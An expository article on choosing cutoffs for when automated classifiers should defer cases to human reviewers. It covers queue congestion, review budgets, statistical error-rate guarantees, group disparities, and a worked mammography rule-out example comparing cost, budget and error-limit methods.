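| | Reviewer hours | Hours of work | Utilization | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After the move | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

Increasing the work by about 3% made the average turnaround seven times as long, from about three minutes to 22. In the simplest textbook queue, turnaround is inversely proportional to the share of time that reviewers are idle. Idle time here fell from 59 hours to 7, a factor of about eight, so the simulated result roughly matches the textbook formula. A slightly wider band could lengthen turnaround just as sharply for a team that is already nearly fully occupied. Planning for 100% utilization leaves no spare capacity for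 busy hours.

Makhijani and colleagues also divide the harm that a review would prevent by the time and effort it takes. This adapts the budget method to reviews of different lengths, where the limit is reviewers' time rather than the number of cases. To rank equally, a five-minute review of a video must prevent ten times as much harm as a thirty-second review of a text post. The calculation also includes predicted views, as Meta's present ranking does, so a case's rank can change while it waits.

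### Deferral under congestion

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model the problem mathematically. Posts arrive one at a time, and the classifier sees only the features it can extract from each post, which the model calls the post's type. For each post, the system decides whether to leave it up or take it down for now, and whether to put it in the review queue. It also decides which waiting post reviewers should take next. A reviewer learns exactly how harmful or harmless the post is and corrects the first decision if necessary.

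Each post has a lifetime of *ℓ* periods, during which people still view it. A wrong decision does damage in each period until a reviewer corrects it. Let *r* be the expected loss per period under the better of the two automatic decisions. This is the averted loss from the ranking above, spread over time. If nobody reviews the post, the total expected loss is *rℓ*. If someone reviews it after *d* periods, the expected loss is *rd*, up to a maximum of *rℓ*, because the automatic decision stands in the meantime. A review after the post's lifetime has ended therefore averts no loss.

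Fixed thresholds do badly here for two reasons, the more obvious being congestion. Lykouris and Weng give the example of one new post per period, all of the same type, and a single reviewer who finishes a review in half of the periods. Because the posts are all the same type, a fixed threshold sends either every post or none. If it sends none, the loss is *rℓ* per post. If it sends all of them, the queue grows until posts expire before anyone reaches them, and the average loss over a long run is still at least two-thirds of *rℓ*. Sending half of the posts would bring the average loss close to half of *rℓ*. A real classifier produces many different scores, so an operator could find a cutoff that sends about the right number, but that cutoff would be right for only one combination of volume and staffing.

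A threshold on average harm also ignores how much the harm varies. Posts of one type may all be mildly harmful, while another type has the same average but mixes harmless jokes with serious threats. Reviewing posts of the second type does more good. The score cutoffs in the example avoid this problem only because every miss in it does the same amount of harm.

The algorithm that Lykouris and Weng propose, called BACID, replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison between the post and the queue. It sends a post to review if

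*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

where *β* is a constant that the operator sets in advance. When reviewers are free, the algorithm picks the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and takes the oldest post of that type. The queue length acts as the price of a review. In the equations for the best allocation, a post deserves review if its value exceeds a price that reflects how scarce reviewers are, and BACID simply uses the current queue in place of that price.

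A later version in the same paper combines types that take about equally long to review. Suppose there is one combined queue, both errors carry a loss of 1 per period, and each post has a lifetime of 10,000 periods. The recommended *β* is then 0.01, and the rule admits a post if 100 times the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s* is at least the number waiting. The band therefore narrows automatically as the queue grows. It runs from 0.05 to 0.95 with 5 posts waiting and from 0.20 to 0.80 with 20. With more than 50 waiting, the rule admits no new posts.

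Lykouris and Weng measure performance by regret, the average extra loss compared with an idealized plan that knows future volume and staffing and reviews chosen posts without delay. In the worst case, the regret of a fixed threshold grows in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so its guaranteed limit only doubles if posts live four times as long. This holds even if volume and staffing vary and the algorithm has no forecast of either. They also prove that no fixed, nonrandom rule based on queue length can guarantee slower growth than the square root in general. BACID's guarantee weakens as the number of types grows, and when the idealized plan may move reviews further ahead in time.

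In a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two, BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while the alternatives did much worse. One of them based the share of posts it sent to reviewers on the current average volume and staffing but ignored the queue, so using those averages was not enough to keep regret low.

The problem is harder if the system has to learn which types of post are harmful, because it only gets data on the posts that people review. Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but text posts last much longer and always have the longer queue. Under a standard learning method, no video is ever reviewed, so the system has no evidence that videos are harmful and leaves them all up. They propose reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type that the system has too little data on.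 Part of the review budget therefore has to go towards gathering information, even when reviewing another case would prevent more immediate loss.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the idea to a language model that can pass questions to experts. They compute the price directly, as the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes for later questions. If experts finish one question per round with probability *μ* and each waiting question costs *c* per round, clearing a queue of *b* questions costs *cb*(*b* + 1)/(2*μ*), and one more question adds *c*(*b* + 1)/*μ*. The price therefore rises linearly with the backlog, at least when no further questions arrive, which helps explain why queue length works so well as a price. The best threshold also depends on how much time is left.

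In tests on medical exam questions, their method did no better than one that ignored the queue when experts could clear a question every round. When experts were slower, the method that ignored the queue did much worse. Saketos and colleagues, like Lykouris and Weng, assume that the experts are always right, so neither analysis covers tired reviewers who make more mistakes as the backlog grows.

### Limits for each reviewer

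A total of 1,000 reviews also doesn't account for differences between reviewers. One fraud analyst may be better at spotting stolen identities, another may work only in the mornings, and nobody can take every difficult case.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system called DeCCaF for assigning cases when reviewers have limited capacity. One model estimates whether a case is positive, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to decide it correctly. The organization sets how many cases each reviewer can take from the current batch, such as a day's work. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once, weighting false positives and false negatives by their costs. Only this last step uses the limits, so the organization can change them daily without retraining the models.

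Assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than assigning each case as it arrives. Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time on case X and 90% on case Y, while Ben is right 90% of the time on X and 60% on Y, and each can take one case. If X arrives first and goes to Ana, the better reviewer, Ben must take Y, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving X to Ben and Y to Ana raises it to 1.80.

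Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts, in six scenarios where a missed fraud cost between 3.5 and 88 times as much as a false alarm. On average, it reduced the cost of errors by roughly 8.4% compared with a method that gives each case to the most promising analyst who still has capacity. In the scenario with the lower alert rate and the costliest misses, the results did not show it to be better than random assignment. The experiment also required the classifier to decide roughly as many alerts as each analyst did, so it provides evidence about who should get which case but little evidence about how wide the band should be. Real analysts may also be less predictable than simulated ones.

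Alves and colleagues point out that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and then look worse in a performance review. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data on how people decide.

### Errors that follow the staffing level

The budget method keeps the workload steady by letting the error rate change. In the example with *M* = 100 and *F* = 10, say the staff can do 2,700 reviews a day. With 10,000 cases a day, they review everything scored 0.10 or 0.40, and the system wrongly flags 15 people. If volume doubles with the same mix of scores, all 2,700 reviews go to the 4,000 cases scored 0.10, and the system flags the other 1,300 and every case with a higher score. It then wrongly flags 2,040 people a day, although the classifier is no worse and no one has changed a policy.

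The manager could hold the cutoffs fixed instead, but then the backlog would grow by 2,700 cases a day. More volume means more errors, longer delays or a larger payroll. A congestion-aware algorithm balances errors against delay sensibly, but it does so automatically, from hour to hour, so two identical posts can get different treatment because one arrived during an election and the other on a quiet Sunday. That may be the best use of scarce reviewers and still be hard to explain to the person whose post was removed.

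A budget defined as a percentage adjusts for changes in volume but not for changes in the mix of cases. If the share of cases that are truly uncertain doubles, deferring the same 10% covers a smaller part of them. Fixed-size score groups in mammography have a similar limitation.

Regulators have punished a bank for limiting its alerts based on how many its staff could investigate, not on how risky the transactions were. U.S. Bank capped the alerts from its money-laundering monitoring this way between 2009 and 2014, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018). FinCEN, the Treasury agency that enforces the reporting rules, made the same complaint, since banks have a duty to monitor according to risk. U.S. Bancorp, the parent company, agreed to pay $528 million in a settlement that also covered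 the bank's failure to report one customer's suspicious dealings.

The bank knew its caps were excluding suspicious transactions because it investigated samples that fell just outside the limits. Staff regularly found that more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and sometimes as many as 80%, should have led to a report to the authorities. Employees asked for more resources and lower thresholds, and an examiner warned against tying the monitoring to staff size, but the bank stopped the tests. When it later reanalyzed only the six months before it began to fix the problem, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, about one for every eleven alerts.

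## Setting the cutoffs from a limit on the error rate

Some organizations can't put a cost on their mistakes or set a fixed number of reviews, but they know the highest error rate they will accept. They can let the classifier decide as many cases as that limit allows and send the rest to people. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer this method because costs are often hard to state, such as the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

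If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the organization could choose the cutoffs from a table. For the 10,000 cases in the example, a 2% limit on selective risk would allow the band from 0.05 to 0.90, which gives a risk of 1.2%. In practice, the organization has to estimate the risk from past cases with known outcomes. These cases are called the calibration set because they are used to adjust the cutoff, and their scores may well be uncalibrated.

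The error rate on new cases can exceed the limit if the cutoff is chosen by trying many on the calibration set and keeping the one that automates the most cases while staying under the limit. This procedure tends to select a cutoff on which the system happened to do well in the calibration set. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated it with 200 calibration cases and a 5% limit. The error rate on new cases exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common positives were. With real recordings of faulty machines, it exceeded the limit in up to 68% of trials.

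### Searching for a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm allows for luck. The user supplies a trained classifier with a confidence score for each prediction, *m* calibration cases, an error limit *r*, and *δ*, the acceptable chance that the guarantee is wrong. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence and place the cutoff in the middle.
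2. Count the errors among the cases above the cutoff.
3. Calculate *b*, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count.
4. If *b* is below *r*, lower the cutoff to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat from step 2, halving the remaining range each time.

If the classifier makes *k* errors on *n* accepted cases, *b* is the solution of:

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = *δ* / ⌈log₂ *m*⌉

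The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate were *b*. The right side divides *δ* by the number of cutoffs the search tries, because each one is another chance to see a low error count by luck. Searching by halving tries only 13 cutoffs for 5,000 cases. For a single cutoff and 95% confidence, five errors in 1,000 accepted cases give a *b* of about 1.05%, so an observed error rate of 0.5% in that sample is not low enough to guarantee a limit of 1%.

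The algorithm returns the last cutoff it tried, along with its *b*. The guarantee applies to *b*, so the user still has to check that *b* is below the limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on standard image collections with a *δ* of 0.001. With the error rate limited to 1%, a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes answered 79% of new cases and got 0.92% of those wrong. A similar network with 100 classes answered only 21% of new cases, even with a looser limit of 2%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the algorithm to the identification of molecules.

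The choice of formula for *b* matters a great deal when data are scarce. Zhou and Wang consider a 10% limit on the error rate, 90% confidence and 200 calibration cases, with a correction for trying every possible cutoff. Under the exact formula, a cutoff can be certified if it accepts at least 73 cases without an error. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser bound, it would have to accept 380. That is more than the whole calibration set, so every case would go to a person even if the classifier were perfect.

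### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice of a cutoff into a series of statistical tests. Each test assumes that a cutoff's error rate is above the limit, and the cutoff passes only if the calibration cases make this assumption implausible. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every cutoff that passes has an error rate within the limit, so the organization can pick whichever one automates the most cases.

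Dividing *δ* among a thousand candidate cutoffs would make each test very strict. An alternative is to test the cutoffs in a fixed order, usually from most to least cautious, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the whole of *δ*, provided that the order doesn't depend on the calibration cases.

The method also works for pairs of cutoffs and for several limits at once. A lender could require that at most 1% of approved applicants default and at most 10% of refused applicants would have repaid, then search for pairs that pass both tests. One experiment in the paper used two limits to label images when some were unfamiliar. The first cutoff rejected unfamiliar images, with at most 5% of familiar ones wrongly rejected. The second determined how many possible labels the system gave each remaining image, so that at most 1% of the label sets left out the true label. The system still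 recognized more than 99% of images from another collection as unfamiliar.

### Conformal risk control

A weaker guarantee allows more automation. The method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) present in *Conformal Risk Control* limits the expected loss on the next case. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this is an average over both the next case and the calibration sets that the organization might have drawn. For a loss between 0 and 1 and *n* calibration cases, the method picks the least cautious cutoff that satisfies:

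(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 allows for the next case being an error.

Suppose a hospital wants the system to clear at most 5% of cancers and has 199 confirmed cancers for calibration. Conformal risk control allows a cutoff that clears nine of them, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. Learn then Test, with 95% confidence and starting from the most cautious cutoff, allows only four. If many hospitals used conformal risk control, their systems would clear 5% of cancers on average, but about 46% of the hospitals would have a cutoff that clears more than 5%. With Learn then Test, about 3% of the hospitals would. A health ministry might be satisfied with the average, but a single hospital has only one cutoff and would probably want the stronger guarantee.

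The published experiments show the same spread. In one, the method had to outline polyps in medical images while missing at most 10% of their area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have gone over 10%.

Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious cutoff never increase the loss. The share of positives cleared meets this condition because lowering the lower cutoff never increases it. Selective risk can violate the condition, as in the cautious manager's case, where a wider band raised it from 1.2% to 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the method can miss its limit by an arbitrary amount.

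*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk by tightening the limit according to how much the result changes when one calibration case is left out. In a test with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above, while Learn then Test was much more conservative. The size of the correction is an estimate, and Angelopoulos has not proved a guarantee for it.

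### How many cases a guarantee takes

Suppose a hospital wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% of the cases its system clears are positive. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no positives among *n* cleared cases would be 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches 2,995. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the same figure for critical errors in reading invoices and bank statements. With one positive, the hospital needs about 4,740 cleared cases, and with two, about 6,300.

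These are minimum sample sizes, and a good system can easily fail a test that uses them. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of finding no positives in 2,995 cases is only 22%. Even a system with a true rate of 0.01% would fail about one time in four. A hospital that wants a good system to pass needs a much larger sample.

It also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose it checks 2,995 cases, finds one positive, and continues to 4,740, hoping to find no more. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Trying several cutoffs also increases the number of cases needed. If Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm searched 13 cutoffs, as it would with about 8,000 calibration cases, certifying one of them would take about 5,560 cleared cases with no positives.

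All these figures assume independent cases. Lonkar warns that several pages from one bank statement, or several invoices that use one supplier's template, give the organization less information than the same number of unrelated documents. Two mammograms of the same woman are not independent either. The cases also need confirmed outcomes, which are hardest to get for those that nobody reviews.

### Which error rate to limit

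A limit of 1% can mean very different things. For the 10,000 cases in the example, it gives these bands:

| Rate limited to 1% | Band | Cases people review | Positives the system clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0.05 to 0.99 | 3,000 | 70 |
| False omission rate | 0.05 to 0.90 | 2,700 | 70 |
| Share of positives cleared | below 0.01 to 0.90 | 9,700 | 0 |

Selective risk counts both kinds of error, so the 15 negatives among the highest-scoring cases are enough to exceed the limit, and people have to review that group. The false omission rate does not depend on the upper cutoff, so a system that flagged every case above 0.05 without human review would also meet the limit. The 0.90 in the second row is carried over from before. The third limit is by far the strictest, because the 70 positives among the 7,000 lowest-scoring cases are 8.4% of all positives.

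A limit on the false omission rate does little to prevent missed cases unless it is well below the prevalence. If 0.76% of women have breast cancer, a hospital could clear every woman without looking at any mammograms and still meet a 1% limit. Even under a 0.1% limit, a system that clears 6,000 of 10,000 women could miss six of the 76 cancers.

The false omission rate is also an average over all cleared cases, so adding easy cases lets the system clear riskier ones. With a 3% limit, the system in the example can clear every case scored 0.10 or lower. If the organization added another 20,000 cases scored 0.01, the system could also clear the 700 cases scored 0.40, because only 750 of the 29,700 cleared cases, or 2.5%, would be positive. People with a 40% chance of being positive would go unreviewed because many healthy people had been added. The cost method avoids this problem because it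 limits the risk of each cleared case instead of the average risk.

The error rate can also give some cases more weight than others. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) used language models to decide which grants to American universities were for research, based on 121,070 short descriptions from tax filings. With a 5% limit on errors weighted by dollars, one method accepted the machine's labels for 80% of the dollars outside the human-labeled sample. When the limit applied to the number of descriptions, the method accepted none, partly because the 651 descriptions labeled by people came from a sample that favored large sums and provided little information about the many small grants. An organization therefore needs to choose which error rate to limit before it collects calibration cases. Koomullil does not claim a proven guarantee for the dollar-weighted rule, although the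 rule stayed within its limit in simulations.

Another approach is to compare the system with present practice. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss an organization will accept relative to that practice, such as five percentage points of sensitivity. Suppose people currently review all 10,000 cases and miss 20% of positives, whatever the score, so they find 668 of the 835. With the band from 0.05 to 0.90, the system flags 285 positives itself and the reviewers find 384 of the 480 they receive, for a total of 669. A 5% limit on the share of positives cleared would rule out this band, even though it finds one more positive than present practice. Reviewers would have missed 14 of the 70 cleared positives anyway, so a net false omission rate counts only the other 56, while a gross rate counts all 70.

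The comparison also depends on the upper cutoff. If the system only clears cases and people review everything else, the reviewers find 612 positives, or 73% of the total. That is nearly seven percentage points below present practice, which is outside the margin.

A non-inferiority margin makes sense if the realistic alternative is the people now doing the work, but it makes their performance, failings included, the standard. Sensitivity could also fall by almost five points with each new system if each only has to come within the margin of the one before it.

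### Groups that the average hides

A system can meet its overall limit while exceeding that limit for one group. If 10% of cleared cases come from a group with a false omission rate of 5.5%, and the rate for everyone else is 0.5%, the overall rate is 1%.

Widening the band may not help the worse-off group, and even when it does, it can increase the gap in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which models are known to rely on misleading shortcuts. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, where words such as "not" can mislead a model. When the model answered every case, it was right 65% of the time on the worst group and 77% on the next worst. When it answered only the half it was most confident about, these figures rose to 75% and 95%, so the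 gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

The results were worse when the model had to identify hair color in photographs. It was right less than half the time on the worst group, and its accuracy on that group fell as it abstained more. Another task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed. On this task, abstaining more raised accuracy on the worst group at first and then lowered it.

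A confidence cutoff removes the least confident answers first, so it leaves the errors that a shortcut produces with high confidence. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, accuracy on a group rises steadily as the model abstains more if the model was right more than half the time on that group before abstaining, and falls steadily otherwise. Even when accuracy improves for every group, it may improve faster for the groups that the model already serves best.

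As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the model to do as well as possible on the group where it performed worst. Accuracy then rose for every group as the model abstained more, although small gaps remained on two datasets. This training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. They measured only the accuracy of the automatic decisions and left open whether it is fair to send more cases from one group to people, which could mean more careful decisions for that group or just longer waits.

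Zhou and Wang later tried another remedy, calculating a cutoff for each group in the calibration set and using the strictest. In simulations that tested new groups against a 10% limit, this reduced the share of trials that broke the limit from 27% to 1%, but it also cut coverage from 62% to 2%, partly because each group had too few calibration cases. By the sample-size calculation, a hospital would need about 5,300 cleared cases without a positive in each of ten groups, or 53,000 in all, to guarantee with 95% overall confidence that every group's false omission rate is below 0.1%.

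Angelopoulos instead adjusts the scores. In a test on predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, the adjustment removed nearly all the average bias for five overlapping race and sex groups. Removing this bias makes a group's average score match its actual rate of reoffending, but it does not limit the errors in the group's automatic decisions.

### Cases unlike the calibration set

The guarantees also assume that future cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. Zhou and Wang tested what happens when this assumption fails, using a detector of AI-generated images. They set the cutoff with images from four generators and tested it on images from three others. The error rate never exceeded the 20% limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but it exceeded the limit 21% of the time with two and every time with all three.

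The effect of a change in the mix of cases depends on which error rate the organization has limited. Suppose the share of positives in the example doubles, but the scores of positives and negatives are distributed as before. With a lower cutoff of 0.05, the system still clears 8.4% of positives, so it still meets a limit on that share. But the false omission rate rises from 1% to about 2.2%. A hospital that moves a cutoff from general screening to a high-risk clinic could therefore exceed its limit on the false omission rate while still meeting a limit on the share of positives cleared.

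Conformal risk control can correct for a change in the mix of cases by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but only if the organization knows how the mix has changed. Organizations often notice drift only after outcomes arrive, and by then the system has decided many cases under a guarantee that no longer applied.

### When no cutoff meets the limit

An organization may have too few reviewers to meet its error limit. Suppose it limits selective risk to 1% and has staff for 2,500 reviews. In the example, meeting that limit takes 3,000 reviews, and 2,500 reviews can reduce selective risk only to 1.4%.

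Lonkar proposes a rule for this situation in financial document processing. The organization first sets a maximum rate for each kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount or a lost minus sign, and a maximum share of documents that people can review. It then chooses the confidence cutoff with the lowest expected cost among those that meet every limit. To meet an error limit, the upper confidence bound on the error rate must fall within it, not just the observed rate. If no cutoff meets every limit, the system is "not qualified for autonomous processing", and nobody may loosen the cutoff after seeing the test errors. The framework is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no trial of it.

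A system can fail this test because it is inaccurate, because there are too few reviewers, or because the calibration set is too small to prove its accuracy. More calibration cases would help only with the last of these. Zhou and Wang's faulty-machine detectors were so weak that, even with a 20% limit on the error rate, the methods with guarantees sent almost every recording to a person.

The rule prevents an organization from doing what U.S. Bank did when it let the size of its staff determine which suspicious transactions it would examine. But after disqualifying the system, the organization in the example would still have enough reviewers for only a quarter of its 10,000 cases, so it would have to hire more, accept a backlog, improve the classifier or openly adopt a higher limit before testing again. A hospital whose radiologists already read every mammogram can carry on as before. But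 if a platform that receives far more posts than people could read switches its classifier off, most harmful posts will stay up.

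## The three methods applied to the same mammograms

Costs, review budgets and error limits can lead to very different cutoffs for the same cases. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports counts detailed enough to try all three methods. The researchers scored 114,229 screening mammograms from one American site with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year. Radiologists had already read every mammogram without Mirai. Doctors confirmed cancer within 12 months in 864 cases (0.76%). The radiologists had recalled 716 of these and missed 148. They had also raised 9,176 false alarms.

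For each cutoff, Bernstein and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had cleared every mammogram scoring at or below that cutoff and radiologists had read the rest. This is a rule-out arrangement, with no upper cutoff. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so nobody would have looked at the ones the system cleared.

### Gross, net and adjusted false omission rates

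With a cutoff of 0.20, the system clears 85,220 mammograms, 223 of which are positive. The gross false omission rate is the ordinary false omission rate, 223/85,220, or 0.26%.

Radiologists had also missed 82 of those 223 cancers, so rule-out changed nothing for those women. The other 141, which radiologists had caught, are net misses. The net false omission rate counts only these and is 0.17%.

The adjusted rate also gives rule-out credit for cancers it might help radiologists find. The mammograms left for them at this cutoff include 66 cancers that they had missed. With fewer mammograms to read and more cancers among them, they might now catch some. If they caught 30%, or about 20, the balance would be 121 additional missed cancers, and the adjusted rate would be 0.14%. In general, if radiologists find a share *p* of the cancers they used to miss among the retained mammograms:

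gross rate = all cleared cancers / cleared mammograms

net rate = net misses / cleared mammograms

adjusted rate = (net misses − *p* × retained cancers that radiologists had missed) / cleared mammograms

The adjusted rate subtracts cancers found in one group of women and divides by the size of another. It can be negative, so it is not a probability. Both the adjusted rate and the net rate describe how rule-out would change a hospital's total number of missed cancers, and that change is easier to understand as a count.

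### Four cutoffs for one population

| Basis for the cutoff | Cutoff | Reads removed | Cancers cleared | Net misses | False alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error limit: no net increase in missed cancers, if *p* is 30% | 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 2,444 |
| Costs: one net miss is as bad as 500 reads | 0.07 | 52,200 (46%) | 82 | 46 | 3,239 |
| Budget: half the reading | 0.08 | 56,620 (50%) | 98 | 56 | 3,565 |
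| Youden's index | 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 5,803 |

Bernstein and colleagues worked out the cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.20 as illustrations, not recommendations. The cost and budget rows are new calculations from their published counts, not results of the study.

### No net increase in missed cancers

At 0.05, the system clears 30 cancers that radiologists had caught and refers 129 that they had missed back to them. If they now find 30% of the 129, they catch about 39 more, so missed cancers fall by nine. At 0.06, they would catch 36 more, but the system would clear 40 that they had caught. The highest cutoff in the table that meets the limit is therefore 0.05. The adjusted rate there is slightly negative, and Bernstein and colleagues report it as zero.

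Everything here depends on the 30%, which they chose for illustration. They also tried other values:

| Share of previously missed cancers that radiologists find | Highest cutoff with no net increase | Reads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

If radiologists find none of the retained cancers that they used to miss, even a cutoff of 0.02 adds two missed cancers. To avoid missing more cancers than before, they would need to find 23% of these at a cutoff of 0.05 and 53% at 0.08. At 0.20, even finding all 66 would leave 75 more missed cancers than before.

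A flat 30% is also implausible at low cutoffs. At a cutoff of 0.02, the system removes only a tenth of the reading, yet the assumption implies that radiologists would find 44 more cancers. Bernstein and colleagues expect the share to change with the cutoff, and they warn that radiologists may also recall more healthy women. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026), radiologists recalled 31% of the women they were told Mirai had prioritized, compared with 21.5% of similar women on ordinary days.

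OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which a different AI system cleared 19,917 of 31,301 exams and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. This strategy found 54 cancers that ordinary double reading of the same exams had missed. It missed 24 that ordinary reading had found, including 11 in exams that the system had cleared. The net gain was 30 cancers, although the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. But the AI support may account for much of the gain, so the trial cannot show how much radiologists would benefit from only a shorter list with a higher proportion of cancers.

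The limit also leaves little margin for chance. With 30 net misses in the sample, the exact bound used for error limits allows a long-run figure of about 41 at 95% confidence, more than the 39 cancers gained. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) allows for chance by calculating a 99% upper bound on the cancer rate among cleared exams. Its system cleared 13% to 22% of exams when it aimed to retain 95% or 98% of cancers. The higher figure of 36% comes from a cutoff of 0.05, which retains only 94% of cancers. In the table from Bernstein and colleagues, retaining 98% would mean a cutoff of 0.03 and a 21% reduction in reading, before any allowance for chance.

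Even if the total stays the same, different women are affected. The 30 women whose cancers the system clears do not benefit from radiologists now finding cancers in 39 others, and a hospital would have to explain to those 30 why nobody looked at their mammograms.

### Half the reading

A hospital that can staff only half its current reading would set the cutoff at about 0.08. That leaves 57,609 mammograms for radiologists to read, about 500 more than half, so the exact cutoff would be a little higher. The system would clear 56 cancers that radiologists had caught, or 8% of those they caught.

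Data from elsewhere suggest that this loss is not limited to one site. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed two earlier simulations that used other models. Ruling out half the patients would have missed about 9% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at an American hospital, and about 5% in Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram.

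The budget method would halve the reading even if the model ranked mammograms badly and the system cleared 200 cancers that radiologists had caught.

A budget does not guarantee the workload either. Chung and colleagues used one at the other end of the scale, to choose which women at a San Francisco hospital to offer an immediate reading and same-day follow-up tests. They set the cutoff to select the top 10%, using what appear to be the same 114,229 mammograms. In practice it selected 525 of 4,145 women, or 12.7%. The staff still gave immediate readings to 94 of the 100 women who enrolled. An earlier project they cite had planned for 14% and got 29%.

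### The price of a net miss in reads

Raising the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.08 saves 15,493 reads and adds 26 net misses, or about 600 reads saved per additional net miss. A hospital that considers a net miss worse than 600 extra reads should not raise the cutoff that far, although a smaller increase might still be worthwhile.

With a net miss valued at 500 reads, multiplying the net misses at each cutoff by 500 and subtracting the result from the reads saved gives:

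| Cutoff | Reads saved | Net misses | Reads saved minus 500 per net miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 33,566 | 18 | 24,566 |
| 0.05 | 41,127 | 30 | 26,127 |
| 0.06 | 47,134 | 40 | 27,134 |
| 0.07 | 52,200 | 46 | 29,200 |
| 0.08 | 56,620 | 56 | 28,620 |
| 0.09 | 60,493 | 65 | 27,993 |
| 0.20 | 85,220 | 141 | 14,720 |

The best cutoff is 0.07, and it remains the best in the full table for any value between about 440 and 670 reads. However, this result depends on very few cancers. The cutoffs 0.07 and 0.08 differ by ten net misses, and if they had differed by only eight, 0.08 would have been better.

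The average number of reads saved per net miss can make a high cutoff look better than it is, because most of the savings come from the lowest scores. A cutoff of 0.20 saves about 600 reads per net miss overall, which seems to justify it if a net miss is valued at 500 reads. But raising the cutoff from 0.19 to 0.20 saves 1,430 reads and adds six net misses, or about 240 reads per miss. Choosing 0.20 therefore makes sense only if missing a cancer that a radiologist would have caught is about as bad as 240 extra reads.

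Youden's index sets the threshold at 0.20 without anyone having to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. At this prevalence, it implicitly weighs one missed cancer the same as 131 false alarms. That weighting means something different in a rule-out arrangement, because the index counts each cleared negative as an avoided false alarm. Radiologists had already cleared 79,194 of the 84,997 negatives cleared at 0.20, so for those women rule-out only saves a read. In effect, using the index trades one missed cancer for about 131 cleared negatives, most of which would never have been false alarms.

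The counts are necessary because Mirai's scores are not calibrated. Of the mammograms scored between 0.05 and 0.08, only 0.3% were positive. If a hospital set *M* at 500 reads, the formula for the lower cutoff, *R*/*M*, would give 0.002. No mammogram scored that low, so radiologists would have to read every mammogram.

### Adding the false alarms

The cost calculation so far leaves out the false alarms that rule-out avoids, which makes high cutoffs look worse than they should. Raising the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.08 avoids 1,121 false alarms, or 43 for each additional net miss.

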